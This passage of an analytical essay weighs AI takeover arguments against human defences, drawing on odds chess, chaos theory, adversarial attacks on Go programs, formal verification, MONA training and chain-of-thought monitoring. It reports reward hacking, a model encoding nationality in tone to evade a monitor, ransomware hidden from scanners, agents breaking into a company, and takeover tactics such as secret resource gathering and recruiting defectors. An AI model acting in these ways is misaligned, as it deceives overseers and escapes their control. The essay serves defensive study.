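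Blitz results have since contradicted that estimate. In March 2025, Kaufman judged that with five minutes a game plus three seconds a move, a typical player rated 2400 would beat Leela at queen odds and one rated 2300 would lose. If the break-even point is around 2350, a 2500 grandmaster would score about 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may well be right about slow games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even at rook odds with 90 minutes each, and a queen is a much bigger handicap.

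They were right that any player will lose with a large enough disadvantage, but they underestimated how much of an advantage people need when time is short. Takeover arguments require only that an AI could overcome people's lead, not that it be omnipotent. Nobody has a figure for how large a lead an AI could overcome.

The error also lends some support to the reply that human strategy may be far from the best possible. Kaufman, who has played and studied odds chess for decades, wrote in 2025 that the project kept passing the limits its members had expected. If experts can misjudge the limits of a game with fixed rules, it is risky to infer the limits of strategy in world affairs from the best strategists so far. This removes a reason to be confident that those limits are close, but doesn't show that they are far away, and politics could still leave less room for skill than chess does.

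Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that physics would constrain an AI. It would still need a source of energy, and they expect that an AI asked to design a fusion power plant would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments. These constraints are a good reason to doubt that an AI could produce revolutionary machines overnight, but a weaker reason to expect people to win against it, since the weapons that decided past wars were subject to the same physical laws.

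### Long plans in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a different case for limits on strategy. They accepted that AI would surpass people at much technical work, including software engineering and hacking. But they doubted that it would gain much from elaborate long-term plans, because the world is too unpredictable.

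In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every *D* days, a forecast stays useful for about

D × log₂(L / e) days

where *e* is the error at the start and *L* is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Suppose that errors double every two days and that *L* is 100 times *e*. The forecast is then good for about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend that to only about 33 days. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as the average temperature for the month.

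Barak and Edelman expect company strategy and politics to behave similarly. They cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average in intelligence and doctors scored 1.2 above. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

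However, brighter executives do seem to end up running larger companies. In the same data, executives of the smallest companies scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, less than half as far above it as those who ran the largest. The comparison also covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it can't show what a much larger difference would do.

Their point about opponents is stronger. People facing a hostile AI would have AI tools of their own. So an AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who used AI for every task with a clear short-term result, such as writing secure software or designing a weapon. If long-term planning adds little, the hostile AI's remaining advantage would be small.

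Barak and Edelman give a warning from chess in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. A person can still draw against a program by using an equally strong one, but only by letting it choose the moves. People who relied on AI tools this way in a real conflict would need to be sure that the tools would act in their interests.

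A commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long plan that gives it a decisive advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. Their argument makes these plans less likely, but it describes a general tendency, which can have exceptions.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's assumptions about AI are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced AlphaZero, had achieved "very limited success" outside games and similarly simple settings. Companies now use it to train language models on mathematics, programming and long computer tasks.

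Barak and Edelman had a sensible reason to expect difficulty. If each step of a task carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk at each step, a program completes a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts and has almost nothing to learn from. But if the risk at each step falls to 0.01%, the program succeeds about 90% of the time. A language model that has already learned a great deal from text makes far fewer fatal mistakes than a program that starts from random moves.

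Barak and Edelman also expected AI to be strongest at tasks with short-term goals. Much of the evidence still fits that view, though such tasks have become much longer. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could handle the engineering but not the open research questions. This resembles Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive.

Short-term goals have turned out to offer less protection than the essay implied. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July were only trying to do well on a test. The break-in shows that an agent can take drastic, unforeseen steps toward a goal it could reach within days. Barak and Edelman had warned that systems with short-term goals could still be dangerous, but thought such systems could not, by design, aim to take over the world. The break-in doesn't contradict that, since the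 agents did not seek lasting power.

### Steering without forecasting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where the hand will be in a minute, but can keep the broom upright by reacting to each wobble. One commenter on titotal's post suggested that even a very intelligent agent might find it easier to control the planet's weather than to predict it a year ahead.

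A small example shows why. Suppose that a system's distance from where the AI wants it doubles at every step, and that the AI can then correct it:

new distance = 2 × old distance − correction

Without corrections, a distance of 1 grows to more than a billion in 30 steps. If the AI measures the distance at each step, with an error of at most 1, and sets the correction to twice the measurement, the new distance never exceeds 2, however long the process continues, even though the AI has no long-range forecast.

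This reply works well against the claim that an AI could not pursue a goal for years in a chaotic world. Companies and governments already pursue long-term goals by checking results and adjusting their plans, and an AI could do this more often and in more places at once.

Course correction works less well if the AI is weak. In the example, the AI must be able to make corrections as large as 6. If it could correct by no more than 1, any distance greater than 1 would keep growing despite its corrections. An AI steering a real society would need up-to-date information and enough influence to correct its course in time, resources it lacks at the start. Its human opponents would also make corrections, and they wouldn't need to predict the AI's moves either.

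Some plans can't use feedback. An AI that releases a virus or launches a missile may have no chance to correct a mistake. Barak and Edelman's argument still mostly holds for a single irreversible act whose success depends on events months later.

### Choosing when to fight

In an odds game, one player starts at a disadvantage and neither can delay the start. Another commenter on titotal's post argued that, outside a game, a smarter side with fewer resources would delay the conflict. It would cooperate, make alliances, hide, and gather resources until it was no longer at a disadvantage. By this argument, stories in which an AI goes to war while people still control everything assume that it makes a mistake most humans would avoid.

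This is a strong objection to reading titotal's experiment as a forecast. Small advantages can also add up over time. Suppose that better judgement gives an AI a 55% chance of winning each of many bets of equal size. Its chance of being ahead is 55% after one bet, 84% after 101, and 99.9% after 1,001. The same slight advantage could therefore make an AI rich over many bets, even if it would be foolish to stake everything on one attack.

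But an AI that gathers resources in secret risks being discovered. If each bet had a 1% chance of exposing a hidden plan, the AI would get through 101 of them undetected only 36% of the time. So waiting helps most when the AI can grow through ordinary, legal activity that gives nobody a reason to investigate, and least when people limit what an AI can own or control whatever its apparent intentions.

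Real contests also allow deception, new technology and defection, as titotal acknowledged. Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, and each defection from the larger side to the smaller narrows the gap by two. If one side has 30 supporters and the other has 10, the sides are equal once ten people switch. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But their examples involve persuading a particular individual to give up something it wants, whereas an AI could look for anyone willing to help. Even if it could win over only one person in a thousand, it would gain a thousand helpers from a million conversations.

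New technology could matter more than any of this, because it can make the other side's resources useless. But this part of the reply also needs the most support, since an AI would first need laboratories to develop the technology.

People can change the game as well. One commenter thought human institutions were so badly designed that an AI only slightly smarter than people could topple them. The commenter's example was Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's forgery of British banknotes during the Second World War, which they believed could have destroyed the British economy by flooding it with fake money. Another commenter answered that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge. Unlike a losing chess player, a government can restore an earlier position and change the rules, provided that it notices the attack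 in time and still controls the records.

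## Can people guard against moves they cannot foresee?

A bank that keeps spare copies of its records can recover from a fire, a flood or a forgery without having predicted any of them. Takeover arguments that rely on surprise often leave out such cases and go from the claim that people could not anticipate an AI's plan to the claim that they could not guard against it. Whether the second claim follows depends on whether a stronger opponent has weaknesses that people can use, and on how much people have to assume about an attack to defend against it.

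### Move 78

Lee Sedol had lost the first three games when he played the fourth, as White, on 13 March 2016. Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, reported that Michael Redmond saw Lee's strategy as taking territory early and invading AlphaGo's area at the last minute. Lee had been trying this since the second game without success.

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the centre, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87, according to tweets by Demis Hassabis quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned after move 180.

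The policy network's low prior for move 78 may explain why AlphaGo did not foresee it, but not why AlphaGo misjudged the position for another eight moves after the stone was on the board. AlphaGo was in much the same situation as the commentators who saw move 37 and took it for an error.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, a stronger program, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. So Lee won because AlphaGo had a blind spot, not because the position was beyond saving. But the blind spot didn't make Lee the favourite. Hassabis reported at the time that Redmond thought AlphaGo made a similar mistake at move 48 of the fifth game, which AlphaGo still won.

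This game led Yudkowsky to propose the Kasparov Window, in which a machine is superhuman but still beatable. He expected debugged, unambiguously superhuman Go programs within a few years. He said MIRI had given little thought to AI that is "superhuman with bugs" because the details depend on how the system works, and because the case arises only if the AI does little or nothing to improve itself. Go programs became far stronger than AlphaGo, but they still had some remarkable bugs.

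### Beating KataGo with bad Go

By 2022, KataGo's best network could compete with top professionals even without searching ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. A way of playing that is trained to exploit one program's weaknesses, rather than to play well in general, is called an adversarial policy.

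The attacker's network started with random weights and learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, including the bad ones, much as Joshi's chess program allowed for an opponent's mistakes. A network that loses every game learns little about winning, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions and versions that searched more.

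The first successful attacker used about 0.13% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. When the attacker also passed, the game ended, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for a large area where a few enemy stones remained. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the amended program. So they trained a new attacker against it, using about 14% as much compute as training KataGo had taken, and this one learned the cyclic attack.

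In a cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. A human player would see the danger in time. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the capture.

The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the amended KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo running ten million simulations a move. That much search would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so adding search is not a practical defense.

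Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays ordinary Go badly.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it from the attacker's game records and played it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones. A professional with a nine-stone start would almost never lose to anyone. Knowing an opponent's flaw can therefore overcome a much larger handicap than general skill can.

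This is encouraging for people who might face a more capable AI, but Wang and colleagues needed another machine to find KataGo's weaknesses. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses.

### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Soon the original attacker could beat the new networks only when they did almost no search. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring of stones and won 47% of 400 games against one of the new networks running 4,096 simulations a move.

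Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then included more positions and more training. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. The third was a Go program trained with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's usual type of network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups.

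| Defence | Attack | Simulations a move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic attack with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

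In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, but KataGo gives up the stones anyway.

Each repair worked against the attacks it was aimed at. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against this defender at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. A human player can easily handle all the different rings once someone has explained the idea, but the programs had to learn them almost one at a time.

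Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself has little incentive to explore strategies it wouldn't choose. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, using methods other than self-play, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

Given these results, a capable AI could have weaknesses that survive its developers' attempts to remove them, which could help people in a conflict with it. But any AI that people use as a guard could have such weaknesses too, and a hostile AI could search for them.

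### Who gets to practise

There is a good reply on behalf of takeover arguments. Wang and colleagues' attacker could consult KataGo's network as often as it liked, and KataGo did not change between games. Suppose that each of many tricks has a 1% chance of working on a stronger opponent. Someone with one attempt will almost certainly fail. Someone with 500 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

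1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

and if the opponent never changes, the successful trick will probably work again. People fighting an AI for control might get only one attempt, against an AI that learns from whatever they try. Even Lee lost three games before he won one.

The reply is strong, but it doesn't apply to an AI's developers, who have copies of it. Before release, they can put those copies through many staged emergencies and record what makes them fail. They also don't need to practise on the exact system they will face. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could learn an attack on a public program and use it on a private one, and people have since used cyclic attacks against several other Go programs.

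Practising on an AI may mislead people because, as Bostrom objects, it might behave differently in tests, whereas KataGo made the same blunders whoever was watching. An AI could also practise against people if it obtained a copy of their security software. So the advantage belongs to whichever side can practise realistically against the other, which isn't always the more intelligent one.

### Fortresses

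In some chess positions, a player can hold out without any rehearsal. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows one such position, called a fortress, in which White has more pieces but nothing useful to do with them. Black can ignore them and move the king back and forth until the game is a draw.

Stockfish scores this position as a win for White. It scores it as a draw only when its search gets close enough to the 50-move limit, where the game ends because neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn for 50 moves. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better. One commenter thought the flaw would not be hard to fix, but Stockfish's developers accept a change only if the new version does well enough in games against the old one. Fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. Developers of other AI systems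 may likewise leave a weakness alone if it rarely affects results, though an opponent can deliberately seek out the rare case.

Black also needs only to check that White has no way through, not to guess White's plan. This check is possible because the rules of chess list everything a piece can do.

### Defences that need no forecast

Outside chess, people can remove options from an AI. For example, they can cap a trading program's losses at the $10,000 in its account, and the cap holds however original its trades are. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that manages a data centre's workload and may do anything within a safe set of limits. They warn that this works only in fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given result.

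A defender who removes options has to know every route to the outcome they want to prevent, though not every plan that uses those routes. A limit on a trading program's account fails if the program can borrow. Bird and Layzell gave their evolving circuits no capacitors, but one circuit got its signal from nearby computers instead. Banning early passing removed one way for KataGo to lose but left the others open.

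Formal proof is a way to cover every possible input to a piece of software without listing them. Programmers write down what a program *P* must do as a specification *S*, along with their assumptions *A* about the hardware and the input. They then prove that

for every input x that satisfies A, the result P(x) satisfies S

and a computer checks the proof. An attacker who sends *P* an input that nobody had imagined gains nothing, as long as *A* holds and *S* rules out everything harmful.

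In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covers thousands of lines of code and rules out whole classes of attack, but it does not cover how long operations take. In 2018, other researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that recover secret data by timing a processor's access to memory. A proof can be correct and still leave a system open to attacks that use features of the machine missing from the specification. AI systems that write proofs should make them easier to produce, but people would still have to decide what the specification should cover.

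Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that an attack must defeat all of them. If each of *k* safeguards fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is p^k. Now let *q* be the probability that some shared weakness defeats them all at once. The chance of total failure is then

q + (1 − q) · p^k

With three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if *q* is zero but about 2.1% if *q* is 2%. A fourth such safeguard would lower the 2.1% only to about 2.0%. The defender needs to know what the safeguards have in common, but doesn't need to predict the attack.

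Go programs can share a weakness that is easy to miss. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But human players could adapt the attack to both, and Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a program with a different kind of network. A defender who saw only those low win rates might have felt safe letting the attacker's original target and these two programs vote on each move.

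Each of these defences requires people to list routes, assumptions or shared weaknesses rather than every possible attack. That list is usually much shorter, and people can check it in advance. A more capable opponent would still be better at finding what is missing from it.

### Declining plans nobody understands

People can also refuse to let an AI carry out a plan that they don't understand. They then give up

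U(best plan) − U(best plan they understand)

where U is how well a plan would serve them. Refusing move 37 would have cost little by KataGo's estimate, since AlphaGo had other moves that were about equally good. Refusing every unfamiliar move throughout a match might have cost AlphaGo much of its advantage.

Refusing a plan at the last moment may not be enough, because an AI trained with rewards for results may learn to make bad plans look acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore change the training with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which is meant to stop an AI from learning plans whose value people can't see.

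MONA is a response to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that leads to the largest total

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where each *r* is the reward for one step and *T* is the last step. The total can also discount later rewards. An early action therefore earns credit for whatever it makes possible later, including a trick that no reviewer would notice. MONA instead favours the action with the largest

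rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training then gives the AI no incentive to influence later rewards.

In the first experiment with the MONA training method, a version of Google's language model Gemini wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Correct tests earned a reward even if they left out most of the problem. As an invented example, suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and that the code then earns 1 point with easy tests but 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA gives the tests 1 point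 either way, so easy tests have no advantage. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests, and code that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's code earned less reward in training but did better on the good tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. Gemini had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

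With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary included a favourable comment about a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it included a warning that very little disposable income was left. The monitor did not detect the signal. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

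The last experiment used a simple grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The program earned a point for each block it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. A program that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored with both. A program trained with MONA scored once, as the designers intended.

MONA's protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the copy's result determined the approval. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy.

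MONA also can't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Its designers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which may be hard with a very capable AI. MONA removes a reason for a model to learn hidden plans, but the model could still learn them in some other way.

The main drawback of MONA is that it rejects good plans along with bad ones when people can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it, because the foresight behind the move surprised people. An AI trained with MONA could still outperform humans, since people can recognise many good plans that they could not have invented. An overseer could also ask the AI to explain each action, and the bishop move that AlphaZero taught a grandmaster suggests this would save some good plans. But an AI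 whose plans are approved on the strength of its explanations has a reason to make them persuasive rather than true.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. Since the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it is harder to say that the harm AI systems can do is limited. Even so, if only one company adopted MONA, it would risk falling behind competitors that accept any plan that works.

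### Reading the reasoning

DeepMind's staff had to guess at the plan behind move 37, because AlphaGo could give probabilities and estimates but no reasons. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes monitoring this reasoning as a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. It also says that such monitoring will miss some cases.

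The method would help most with surprising plans, because a supervisor may be able to recognize a harmful purpose from the text even without understanding why the plan would work.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model having no reason to hide anything. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains how the company has tried to ensure this. OpenAI trains models on the results of their reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. It also hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look acceptable.

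Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is nevertheless "progressively diminishing". Models now alternate between reasoning, using tools, and exchanging messages with people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes that better training methods and monitors that also examine a network's internal activity will help. But he expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress.

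Penalising whatever a monitor catches can make bad behaviour harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to make money by emailing ransomware to people. A scanner that checks outgoing code would catch the ransomware at first. But if training penalised the AI for each detection, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A penalty on written reasoning could likewise teach a model to stop mentioning a plan without giving it up.

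Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the summary's tone. They think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality before training.

A model's written reasoning is most useful as a safeguard when a plan is too hard for the model to work out silently. Today's models would probably need to write out some of a long, complicated plan to gain power, so parts of it should appear in the text. As models become able to do more without writing, they will be able to form more complicated plans that don't appear there.
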